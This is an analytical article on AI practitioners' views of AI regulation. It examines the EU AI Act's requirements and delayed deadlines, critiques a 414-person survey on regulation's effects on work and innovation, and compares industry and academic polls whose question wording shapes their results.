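# Do AI Practitioners Think Regulation Limits Innovation or Builds Trust?

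## What are practitioners judging when they judge AI regulation?

AI regulation is the set of binding legal rules on how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Until recently, governments mostly relied on general laws, such as those on data protection, product safety and discrimination. In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act. The European Commission's policy page on the law, *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Rules like these respond to familiar ethical risks, including hiring systems that discriminate, benefits decisions that nobody can explain and fake videos that pass for real.

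The people who build, manage and test AI systems have to implement AI regulation, and they disagree about its effects. Some say it raises costs and slows innovation. Others say it strengthens trust and fair practice, and many say both.

### Two causal chains

The argument that regulation limits innovation is that a new rule makes firms do work they would otherwise have skipped, such as writing documentation or commissioning an audit. This work costs money or delays releases, so firms bring out fewer new products. Any of these steps can fail to happen. A firm that already tests its models for bias pays little extra when a law requires such tests, because compliance cost includes only what a firm spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. The money may come out of profits rather than the research budget. A three-month delay may bankrupt a start-up with four months of cash but have little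 effect on a bank.

The claim about trust is that firms respond to the same rule by building safer systems or by producing visible assurance, such as a certificate or label, and that customers then trust and use the systems more. But customers may not notice when a firm becomes more careful, and a certificate may reassure them about a system that is no better than it was.

EU institutions have endorsed both chains. The European Commission writes that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", and that the Act and its companion policies strengthen uptake, investment and innovation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act two years later. In its opening recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the EU concedes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It attributes this burden to delays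 in technical standards and national authorities, without faulting the Act's level of protection. Neither text gives a figure for its claim.

A practitioner can consistently hold both views, partly because the same rule could lead to fewer new products and more use of products. A firm also pays for compliance before its first sale, while a reputation for safety may take years to build. The net effect varies by firm. In an invented example, if compliance costs €200,000 whatever the firm's size and the resulting certificate adds €10 of profit per customer, a firm with 50,000 customers gains €300,000, while one with 5,000 loses €150,000. Staff at the two firms could give opposite answers to a survey question about the same rule, and both would be right about their own firm.

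### Who counts as a practitioner, and what the other words mean

An AI practitioner, in the broad sense, is anyone whose job is to build, manage, test, secure or study AI systems, but surveys define the group differently. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people, including product managers, chief executives, analysts, developers, testers, privacy and security staff, researchers and ethicists. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023) reports a survey of 100 practitioners, defined as people who build AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine learning researchers, many of whom may never have shipped a product or dealt with compliance staff. Percentages of "practitioners" from these surveys are therefore not directly comparable.

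Innovation means creating new or improved products and methods, such as a program that reads medical scans. Nobody can count innovation directly, so studies use proxies such as patents, investment or product launches. Each is imperfect. For example, much software goes unpatented, and many launches are trivial updates. Adoption means using AI tools that already exist, as a hospital does when it buys the scan-reading program.

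Trust is the willingness to rely on an AI system or its maker. More trust is not always better, because some systems don't deserve it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, says that telling people they are talking to a machine lets them "calibrate their trust". People who calibrate well will trust a poor chatbot less.

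Practitioners use "fair practice" to mean two things, and a rule can achieve either without the other. The first is fair treatment of the people a system affects, such as job applicants. The second is equal rules for competing firms, so that careful firms do not lose business to careless ones.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans nine practices, by the European Commission's count, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Among the systems it allows, high-risk ones carry the heaviest duties. A third tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, carries duties to inform people. Most other systems carry almost no duties beyond a general one to support staff in learning about AI, which the Digital Omnibus softened. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as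 the large language models behind chatbots.

A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on credit, or because it is part of a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a surgical robot. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

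Take a company that sells CV-sorting software. Under the Act it has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the software is high-risk. A provider that thinks its system escapes the category, despite serving a listed use, has to document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.
2. It sets up a process for finding and reducing risks, and keeps it going for as long as the product is on sale.
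3. It checks the data used for training and testing against quality criteria, and looks for bias. If nothing else will do, it may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, under strict security and with deletion afterwards.
4. It designs the software so that it keeps logs, comes with usable instructions, allows human oversight, and meets standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
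5. It writes technical documentation that shows all this, and runs a quality management system in proportion to its size. Smaller firms may use a simplified form for the documentation.
6. It assesses whether the system conforms to the Act. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, so this company checks itself. It then signs a declaration and registers the product.
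7. After the sale it monitors how the system performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

A careful company does a good part of this already, which is one reason why estimates of the Act's cost differ so widely.

None of these steps is compulsory yet. The Act originally required them from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An EU regulation amending the Act, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

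| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by older generative systems |
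| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a final date of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large public IT systems.

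The delay followed a campaign by business. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the change gave the business lobby the pace of regulation it wanted, while some civil society groups saw a retreat from hard-won rights. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the new dates only postpone the problem.

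One detail of the delay bears on fairness between firms. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can go on selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A competitor that launches a similar system a month after the date has to meet all of them. (Systems for public authorities lose this privilege in August 2030.)

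The transparency duties did start on time. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission explains, providers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Deployers have had to label deepfakes, label AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Providers of generative systems also have to put machine-readable marks in the output. Only this marking duty had a grace period, which covered systems already on the market before 2 August and ended on 2 December 2026. Source code needs no mark, so the marking duty may never apply to a developer whose product only writes code. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives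 the maximum for the banned practices as €35 million or 7%.

### Voluntary frameworks and the United States

Many practitioners know AI governance mainly through non-binding documents. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Firms can follow all of it, some of it or none. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* places UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries have endorsed, and the OECD's AI principles in the same category. Some surveys ask about laws and voluntary frameworks together, as "governance initiatives". A respondent who calls governance initiatives useful may be thinking of a NIST checklist and may still oppose a law.

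In Europe, the line between regulation and voluntary standards is blurred. Firms don't have to follow technical standards, but the AI Act presumes that a high-risk system built to an official harmonised standard complies with the matching duties, so a firm that doesn't use the standard has more to prove. This is why late standards became a grievance. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The code of practice on marking AI-generated content works in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed it by early August, and firms that don't sign may face more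 requests for information.

As of December 2026, the United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), though bills are pending in Congress. States have passed their own laws. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. An American practitioner who gives an opinion on "AI regulation" may therefore be thinking of a state law, a bill, an older law on discrimination or privacy, or the EU Act, which also binds foreign providers if they sell into the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

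### Perceptions, forecasts and measured effects

"Our documentation work has doubled since the rule came in" is a perception, meaning a person's judgement of what has happened. "The Act will drive start-ups out of Europe" is a forecast. A measured effect is the difference between what happened under a rule and a careful estimate of what would have happened without it. To measure an effect, researchers need a comparison. For instance, they can compare product launches by firms the rule covers with launches by similar firms it doesn't cover, before and after it took effect. To study opinions, they can also run a survey experiment, in which they show randomly chosen groups different information (say, with and without a safety certificate) and can attribute differences in the groups' answers to that information.

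Whether a survey answer can reflect experience of the AI Act depends on when it was collected. Baldwin and colleagues collected their answers in August and September 2024. The Act had entered into force on 1 August, but its first duties did not apply until the following February. Their participants were therefore forecasting, or reasoning from preparation work and older laws. The same is still true of answers about the high-risk duties, which most of the argument is about and which do not apply until December 2027. A firm that expects heavy costs may drop a product before then, but nobody can yet measure the effects of the duties themselves. Until they apply, evidence has to come from older rules and neighbouring fields.

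Practitioners' testimony is also more reliable about the early links of each chain than the later ones. A developer knows how many days the documentation took, but she is badly placed to know whether the industry launched fewer products or whether strangers trusted the result more. Self-interest can also bias testimony, since an engineer may resent the paperwork and a compliance officer may owe her job to it.

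Survey results also depend on who answers, and most surveys of practitioners use convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could reach. Baldwin and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and through sites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Kaggle. Their Prolific participants had to be fluent in English. Of the 411 people who gave a location, 201 were in North America and 16 in Asia, which does not reflect how AI work is distributed across the world. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets programmers do, instead started with a random sample of 4,000 Microsoft developers. That design supports claims about Microsoft's developers, but the published percentages imply that only about 330 took part, and people who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

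A convenience sample can show that some practitioners hold a view and what reasons they give for it, but not how common the view is in the profession. If 40% of the sample says that regulation slows innovation, the share of all practitioners who think so could be quite different. The usual margin of error applies only to random samples, and recruiting more people through the same channels would not fix the problem. The sample can also suggest differences between groups, such as managers and developers, provided that the channels did not attract an unusual kind of manager.

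## What did 414 members of AI development teams say about regulation?

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) reports a survey that deserves a close reading despite its convenience sample, because the researchers asked directly about regulation and let people explain their answers. They published the first results in August 2025 and a revised version under the present title that December, and they listed the revision as under review. They posted the responses and analysis code online, so other researchers can check the figures.

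### Who answered

The University of Maine researchers used Prolific to recruit 450 people who used AI tools at least once a week, knew common programming languages and had more than two years of work experience. Prolific does not let researchers select people by job role, so they chose people from software-related industries. They paid these participants an average of $12.58 an hour. Another 356 responses came from online forums, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Forum participants could enter a raffle for one of four $25 gift cards.

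Of these people, 120 on Prolific and 154 on the forums did not finish, and two more withheld consent, leaving 530 complete responses. Baldwin and colleagues then removed people who had finished in under three minutes, 25 forum participants whose answers duplicated someone else's, and nine people who had not written in English.

Baldwin and colleagues also looked for answers written by a chatbot. Earlier research had found that language models, given similar tasks, tend to produce texts of similar length with a narrower vocabulary than people use. The researchers flagged participants whose answers were abnormally long or resembled one another in length, wording and grammar. They removed 24 people, nine from Prolific and 15 from the forums. This method would probably miss someone who asked a chatbot for short, varied answers. The researchers concede that some machine-written answers may remain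 and that they may have removed some real professionals.

The final sample had 276 people from Prolific and 138 from the forums. The filters removed 116 of the 530 people, but the stated reasons account for at most 82 of those removals.

| Role | People | Of whom have developed AI professionally |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, software architects and data scientists | 195 | 142 |
| Managers and executives | 76 | 62 |
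| Requirements analysts and product managers | 54 | 39 |
| Testers and IT maintenance staff | 29 | 20 |
| AI researchers | 26 | 22 |
| Security and privacy specialists | 19 | 13 |
| Ethicists and legal staff | 5 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **414** | **307** |

A quarter of the sample, 107 people, had no professional experience of developing AI, so "members of AI development teams" describes the whole group only loosely. Most of these 107 used AI tools every week, and the overall percentages on regulation include their opinions. Developers dominate the sample, and the five ethicists and lawyers are too few to support conclusions about their professions.

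### Harm to one's work and the future of technology

Baldwin and colleagues asked participants whether AI governance initiatives had a negative effect on their own work. They separately asked how such initiatives and regulations would affect the future of technology in the participants' field.

Asked whether regulation negatively affected their own work, 48% said no, 25% said yes, and 15% were unsure. The other 12% chose not to respond. Among those who did respond, the shares are about 55%, 28% and 17%. A "no" does not necessarily mean approval, since a tester who has never come across a rule at work would give that answer, and so would a privacy officer who finds the rules helpful.

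Of the respondents, 66.5% expected regulation to have at least a somewhat positive effect on the future of technology in their field, 23.1% were neutral or uncertain, and about 10% expected a negative effect. The 66.5% combines mild and strong approval, so some of these respondents may favor regulation only slightly.

While 25% of participants said that governance hurt their own work, only about 10% expected it to harm technology. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 15% of all participants, or three in five of those who reported harm to their work, did not expect governance to be bad for technology. Some of them may see compliance as a nuisance for themselves that does some good for everyone else. Others may expect the harm to fade. Counting the people who say governance hurts their work would therefore overstate how many think it is bad for technology.

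In the open answers, about half of the 25% who reported harm were mostly concerned that regulation may limit innovation. This is the closest figure to the claim that regulation limits innovation, and it amounts to about 52 people, or one participant in eight, if the 25% refers to all 414 participants. It probably does, because the researchers had answers to both regulation questions from people with and without experience of developing AI. The number is smaller if "half" refers only to people who wrote an explanation.

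The one-in-eight figure covers only people who reported harm and gave innovation as their main concern, not everyone who believes that regulation slows innovation. Some people who were unsure about harm raised the same worry, and people who said their work was unharmed may share it.

### The reasons people gave

Participants who reported harm mentioned operational difficulties and costs as well as effects on innovation. One wrote that a company that fails to comply may face legal action, fines and damage to its reputation. Firms avoid these consequences by following the rules, so they count against regulation only if the rules are so unclear or demanding that careful firms break them by accident. A participant who expected a negative effect on technology supported laws on data and privacy protection but thought that people outside the industry sometimes write them, and that this had already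 hurt the European technology market.

Participants who thought regulation did not harm their work often mentioned trust. One argued that a higher authority regulating data safety "will increase our and our client's trust in the systems", though the participant could only guess at the client's trust.

Several answers combined both arguments. One participant, whom the researchers quote among those reporting harm, expected that rules "might initially pose challenges, such as increased compliance costs and slower innovation", but would benefit the industry in the long run by building trust, ensuring fair practices and making development more responsible and sustainable. So the 25% who reported harm include people who favour regulation on balance.

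The order is plausible, but the prediction has no date, so costs observed today can't refute it. It is also little help to a small company that runs out of money in the meantime. A participant who was unsure about harm made a similar point, writing that compliance costs and slower innovation could put smaller companies at a disadvantage, but added that it was important to maintain certain standards.

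These last two answers both use the phrase "regulations for mitigating AI ethics risks" and then pair compliance costs with slower innovation. The phrase may echo the question. The pairing may be something many people in the industry repeat, or the two people may have asked similar chatbots for help. If either is true, the answers would be poor evidence of what the two people had seen at work.

The researchers give few counts for these themes, so the quotations show the range of reasons but not how common each was. For most open questions, apparently including these, the first author sorted the answers into themes and the last author reviewed the result. The estimate of "about half" therefore depends largely on one person's reading of short, sometimes ambiguous comments.

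### Ethics requirements and other obstacles

Baldwin and colleagues asked 34 requirements analysts, all with experience of developing AI, how ethics requirements affected their projects. Their answers draw more on experience than the forecasts do, because requirements analysts write down what a system has to do before developers build it and see what happens when someone adds an ethical condition. Twenty (58.8%) said the requirements enhanced the outcome, ten (29.4%) said they hindered it, three saw no effect, and one preferred not to say.

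The balance is two to one in favour, but three people at each extreme of the scale could shift it noticeably, because each answer is worth about three percentage points. Analysts may also think well of requirements because writing them is their job. Most importantly, a company can adopt ethics requirements without any law. A team can drop a useless requirement it chose for itself, but it has to keep one imposed by law. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that ethical constraints always get in the way of good products, but weaker evidence about legal constraints.

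Baldwin and colleagues also asked participants without AI development experience which factors limited their companies' involvement with AI, and then why. They sorted 106 written explanations into themes, and some fell under more than one.

| Reason for limited use of AI | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Security and privacy concerns | 31 |
| High costs of reliable AI systems | 20 |
| Lack of experience | 13 |
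| Lack of established AI applications | 12 |
| Lack of trust in AI systems | 11 |
| Not ready for integration | 6 |
| Regulatory limitations | 5 |
| Other | 18 |

Regulation appears in only five of the 106 explanations, one of them from the insurance industry, which was already heavily regulated. If rules had been a leading obstacle for these companies in 2024, more people would presumably have mentioned them unprompted. But the count may understate the influence of law. Some of the 31 answers about security and privacy concerned customers' consent to the use of their data, and a company may worry about consent partly because privacy law requires it. These participants also did not develop AI themselves and may not have known why their employers held back.

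When participants picked from a list of factors, 38.5% chose lack of trust, about twice the share that chose regulation. Only privacy and security concerns ranked higher, at 45.2%. This gives some support to the trust argument, because rules could increase the use of AI if distrust is holding firms back and rules reduce it. The survey supports the idea that distrust is holding these companies back, but it doesn't show whether rules would reduce that distrust.

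### How well participants knew the rules

Among participants with AI development experience, about 58% to 62% were at least "somewhat familiar" with each governance initiative on the researchers' list. Familiarity was more than 25 percentage points lower among participants without such experience, and the gap was widest for NIST's technical standards (39.7 points) and its AI Risk Management Framework (35.9 points).

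Among the experienced participants, managers knew the initiatives best, and testers and security staff knew them least. North Americans were more familiar than others with every initiative except the EU AI Act, which participants from the EU, the wider European Economic Area and the UK knew best. People at companies with one to five employees or more than 100 were less familiar with the initiatives than people at companies in between. The differences by role, location, company size and gender were statistically significant, even after the researchers tightened their threshold to account for running 16 tests.

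Participants were more familiar with ethical principles than with rules. Among those with AI development experience, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and the right to privacy. Democracy and the rule of law was the least familiar of the nine principles, with 75.7% of this group at least somewhat familiar with it. About 68% said they "always" or "often" considered ethics principles in their work, and about 12% said they "rarely" or "never" did.

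Of the managers who answered, 60% said their company trained employees in AI ethics, 60% said it had ethics guidelines, and about 52% reported regular audits. Of 107 developers, 64.5% said their company assessed the ethical risks and effects of its systems, though the assessments they described ranged from regular security checks to peer review. Staff at companies that already do these things may have less to fear from a law that requires them.

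Self-reports of this kind probably flatter the people who give them. One AI researcher was unusually frank about the ethics statements that accompany research papers, and admitted to lying in them by rewording the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. The researcher found the section an annoyance. A box ticked in that spirit would look the same in a survey as a careful assessment. (Whether legal rules change what developers do is a separate matter, which needs evidence about conduct.)

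### Who held favourable views

Baldwin and colleagues also tried to identify which participants viewed regulation favorably. They used LASSO regression, a statistical method that selects a few useful predictors from many.

An ordinary regression predicts an outcome, such as a person's view of regulation, by adding up other facts about the person, each multiplied by a weight chosen to keep the prediction errors as small as possible. This works badly when there are nearly as many facts as people, because some facts will match the outcome by chance. The researchers faced this problem because their models for participants with AI development experience covered between 141 and 178 people and used 141 or 142 predictors, including age, company size, job role and the AI tools people used.

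LASSO adds a charge for every weight. It looks for the weights that minimise

*sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the weights*

where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how high the charge is. A predictor that improves the predictions by less than it costs gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The larger λ is, the shorter the list of survivors.

Of the remaining predictors, two were linked to more favourable views of regulation. People who often considered ethics in their work tended to view it more favourably (weight +0.333), as did people who knew the principle of environmental and social responsibility (+0.284). The sizes of the weights depend on how the researchers scaled the answers, so the signs are more informative. Only participants with AI development experience reported how often they considered ethics, so that finding applies only to them.

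The model explained 10% of the variance, a measure of how much participants' views differed. Its total squared error was 10% lower than if it had predicted the average view for everyone. The other 90% of the variance reflects chance or factors the model doesn't capture.

The result also does not show that thinking about ethics makes people like regulation. Supporting regulation could instead lead people to pay more attention to ethics. A third factor, such as working at a hospital, could produce both, since a developer there may have to consider ethics every week and may have seen rules work well. Or the link may come from how people answer surveys, since someone who wants to appear responsible will report thinking about ethics and will also speak well of rules. The data cannot separate these explanations because all the answers come from one questionnaire filled in at one sitting.

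LASSO's selection of the environmental principle is also weak evidence that this principle matters more than the others. When several predictors carry similar information, LASSO often keeps one and discards the rest, and a slightly different sample could have led it to keep another. Someone who knows about environmental and social responsibility probably knows the other principles as well, so the remaining predictor may reflect a general interest in AI ethics. To find out whether such an interest changes opinions, researchers would have to give ethics training to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' views afterwards.

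### Selection, wording and time

The people who answered may have been friendlier to regulation than their colleagues. Baldwin and colleagues left ethics out of the survey's description to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. However, Ghanavati, in *Study with AI researchers and development team members*, invited users of the Hugging Face forum to take part in research on "AI development activities" and introduced one of the researchers as an assistant professor of "Management and Computing Ethics", so an attentive reader could still have guessed the theme.

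In the invitation, Ghanavati also asked for two years of work in software development or a related field, which is less strict than the published criterion for forum participants, two years of AI development or research. This may be one reason the sample includes people who had never developed AI.

Dropouts could have skewed the results further. About 43% of the forum participants who consented did not complete the survey, compared with 27% of those on Prolific, who had a more certain reward for finishing. The survey took 20 to 30 minutes, and much of it concerned ethics. If people who found ethics tedious gave up more often, those who finished would be more sympathetic to rules than those who started. That would make the 66.5% too high, though it is unknown by how much.

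Baldwin and colleagues describe the subject of their questions in three ways. They refer to "AI governance initiatives" when reporting on harm to people's work, "initiatives and regulations" when discussing the future of technology, and "future AI regulations" when charting those answers. They measured familiarity with initiatives that included both the binding EU AI Act and NIST's voluntary framework. Approval of voluntary frameworks may have raised the figures, so the survey probably overstates support for binding rules, but finding out by how much would require asking about laws separately.

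Two of the open answers used the phrase "regulations for mitigating AI ethics risks", which may have come from the questionnaire. If so, the questionnaire described regulation by its good purpose, and few people object to mitigating risks. A question about "legal requirements for documentation and audits" might have drawn a less favorable response to the same laws. The question about harm instead prompted people to think of negative effects. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, and part of the gap between 25% and 10% may come from the wording.

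Finally, the answers are more than two years old. The researchers asked about several American policies, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nearly half of the participants worked in North America, and some of them were judging federal policies that no longer exist. In Europe, several of the AI Act's duties have taken effect since participants answered. A participant who expected rules to be a mild inconvenience may since have found that labelling AI-generated content took weeks, or only an afternoon. The same 414 people could give quite different answers today, and it isn't obvious in which direction their views would have moved.

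## Do other surveys of AI professionals find the same balance?

In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, many more people expected regulation to help technology in their field than expected it to do harm. Other AI professionals mostly lean the same way when researchers ask whether they fear too much regulation or too little. But when pollsters ask whether regulation can limit innovation, as many as 87% agree. These results are compatible. They differ mostly because the questions were worded differently, and partly because of who answered and who paid for the surveys.

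The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came closest to asking about the balance directly. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, all living in the United States and doing work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts study AI without building it.

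A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger and more international survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists public funding from UK Research and Innovation.

Most other polls come from organisations with a commercial interest in AI. Solvd (2025), a consultancy that builds AI systems for large companies, polled heads of technology. Collibra (2024), which sells software for governing data and AI, polled managers in that field. NTT DATA's *The AI responsibility gap* (2025) covers executives in 34 countries and promotes the company's own governance consulting. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government and develops tools for testing AI, polled people who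 work in technology.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 AI experts in the US | Aug–Oct 2024 | Pew Research Center | More concerned that the US government will "go too far regulating its use" or "not go far enough" | 28% too far, 56% not far enough, 16% not sure |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers worldwide | June–July 2024 | UK public research funds | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 4.0% regulation (too little, too much or badly made), 1.0% slowing progress |
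| Zhang and colleagues | 524 machine learning researchers | Sept–Oct 2019 | University researchers | "How much trust do you have in each of these organizations" to shape AI for the public good | European Union 1.98 out of 3, United Nations 1.74 |
| MITRE | 200 people in technology | Published Feb 2023 | MITRE | "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection" | 91% agree |
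| Collibra | 307 US managers of data, privacy or AI | July 2024 | Collibra | Support for federal and for state regulation* | 76% federal, 75% state |
| NTT DATA | 2,307 people with a say over generative AI, mostly executives | Sept–Oct 2024 | NTT DATA | Government rules "are unclear, which stifles innovation and hinders investment"* | Over 80% agree |
| Solvd | 500 technology chiefs at large US companies | July–Aug 2025 | Solvd | "Too much regulation will limit innovation"* | 87% agree |
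| Collibra | 313 US managers of data, privacy or AI | Feb 2026 | Collibra | Support for federal rules to disclose and document high-risk AI* | 90% support |

An asterisk marks the sponsor's own summary of a question, which may differ from what respondents read.

### What experts and researchers feared

Pew's experts were twice as likely to worry about too little regulation as about too much. The survey offered "not sure" but no "about right" option, so experts content with the level of regulation they expected had to pick a side or say they were unsure. The 56% who worried about too little regulation may therefore include people with only a mild preference. The experts were also guessing what the US government would do, and they answered before the November 2024 election.

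American adults answered Pew's question much as the experts did, with 58% fearing too little regulation and 21% too much. (These totals come from the full table of answers, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). The web chapter on regulation swaps the two groups' "not sure" shares.) The similarity is a little surprising, because 47% of the experts felt more excited than concerned about AI's growing use, compared with 11% of the public.

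However, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 53% of these experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 56% feared too little regulation, at least 9% must have held both views, and the true overlap is probably much larger. One university expert told Pew's interviewers that members of Congress did not seem to understand AI at all, but that regulating it was very important. Someone with those views could support regulation in a survey and then oppose most of the bills that Congress produces.

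Confidence in companies was no higher. Overall, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but the share was 60% among those at universities and 39% among those at private firms. Staff at firms may see careful work that outsiders miss, or they may be loyal to their employers. If self-interest explained the industry experts' views, they would presumably also trust regulators less than academics do, but the two groups had similar confidence in the government.

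McClain and colleagues had no reliable figures on the profession's make-up that they could use to correct the sample, and they say the results represent only the experts who answered.

The same caution applies even more to the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and offered no payment. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were only 4.3% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, where few people have to get products through compliance review.

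Two thirds of these researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This suggests that most of them wanted some form of accountability, though not necessarily regulation. A researcher might instead want courts to award damages after an accident, or might have in mind a moral duty rather than a legal one.

A question about training data is better evidence of support for rules because it asked about a specific restriction. Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% would allow training only with the creator's explicit permission, as would 43% of industry researchers. Industry researchers supported this rule almost as often as academics did, even though it would be expensive for developers of large models. However, their employers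 would pay for it, and many of these researchers may not have considered the expense.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name their biggest worry about AI, 3,718 wrote an answer. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, misuse in 9.9% and misinformation in 8.8%. Regulation came up in 4.0%, or about 150 answers. That category includes fears of too little regulation, too much regulation and bad policy, and the researchers give no breakdown. In 1.0% of the answers, people worried that progress would slow or stop, but the respondent quoted as an example predicts that development may stall after some years and does not blame the law.

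So at most one researcher in twenty named regulation slowing AI down as their top worry, and the real share is probably well below that. Many more may still believe that regulation slows innovation, because the question was about worries "about AI", which prompts people to think of what AI might do to the world. A researcher who holds that belief might not count it as a worry about AI, or might be more worried about something else, such as fraud.

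Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, before the AI Act and before most people had used a chatbot, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They did not ask whether regulation harms innovation, but 68% of the researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59% supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication. On average, the researchers placed close to "a fair amount" of trust in the European Union to shape AI in the public interest, more than they placed in the United Nations. Many researchers were therefore open to outside checks well before the current argument over compliance costs.

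### The trouble with "too much"

Solvd's 87% is very weak support for the claim that regulation limits innovation, although it looks like the strongest in any of these polls. The question asks about "too much" regulation, which by definition means more than is good. Even someone who thinks AI needs more regulation would agree that too much would do harm.

Suppose ten technology chiefs rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10 and put today's rules at 2. Seven think innovation would do best at 5, because clearer rules would reassure customers, but would suffer if the rules were any stricter. The other three think it would do best at 1. All ten agree that too much regulation limits innovation, but seven want more regulation than they have now.

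If today's rules instead stand at 8, all ten chiefs still agree with the statement about too much regulation, but none wants more rules. The share who agree is 100% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the existing rules are too strict, which is what people arguing about regulation want to know.

Solvd's other result fits this reading. In its press release, Solvd reports that 61% of the same technology chiefs favoured public or government regulation, while 36% preferred regulation led by industry. If all 500 people answered both questions, at least 48% agreed that too much regulation limits innovation and also wanted the government to regulate. But the 61% result concerns who should regulate, so a chief who prefers the government to an industry body may still want it to do very little.

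A poll of 100 senior technology executives in the UK, commissioned by the consultancy Zartis, was better designed in this respect, because it asked about existing regulations and let respondents say the effect was good. According to BetaNews' *UK tech execs want more government oversight of AI*, 38% thought these regulations would impede innovation, and 45% thought they would ultimately encourage it. The near-unanimity disappears when people can give a positive answer. With only 100 respondents, the gap could easily be chance, so opinion is best read as split.

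In the same poll, 72% wanted more regulation. So at least ten of the 100 executives both wanted more regulation and thought the existing rules would impede innovation. They may have thought that better protection was worth some lost innovation, or that the existing rules were the wrong ones.

NTT DATA's figure has a different flaw. More than eight in ten respondents reportedly said that government rules on generative AI are unclear, "which stifles innovation and hinders investment". This combines a claim about the rules with two claims about their effects, so an executive who finds the rules unclear but has kept investing cannot answer accurately. The complaint is also about clarity rather than strictness, and a government could address it by publishing a precise and very demanding rule.

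Some executives in NTT DATA's survey even wanted more oversight. Asked what most affected their organisation's ability to balance innovation with responsibility, 41% of top managers chose a lack of regulatory oversight. The most common choice, at 49%, was the need to train employees in ethical use.

Wording can also push answers toward support for regulation. MITRE's statement included a good purpose for regulation, "adequate consumer protection", and the questionnaire by Baldwin and colleagues may have included one too. Collibra reports that 99% of the managers in its 2024 survey cited threats that make regulation necessary. Anyone who picked a threat from such a list accepted that regulation was necessary, whatever they thought of any actual law.

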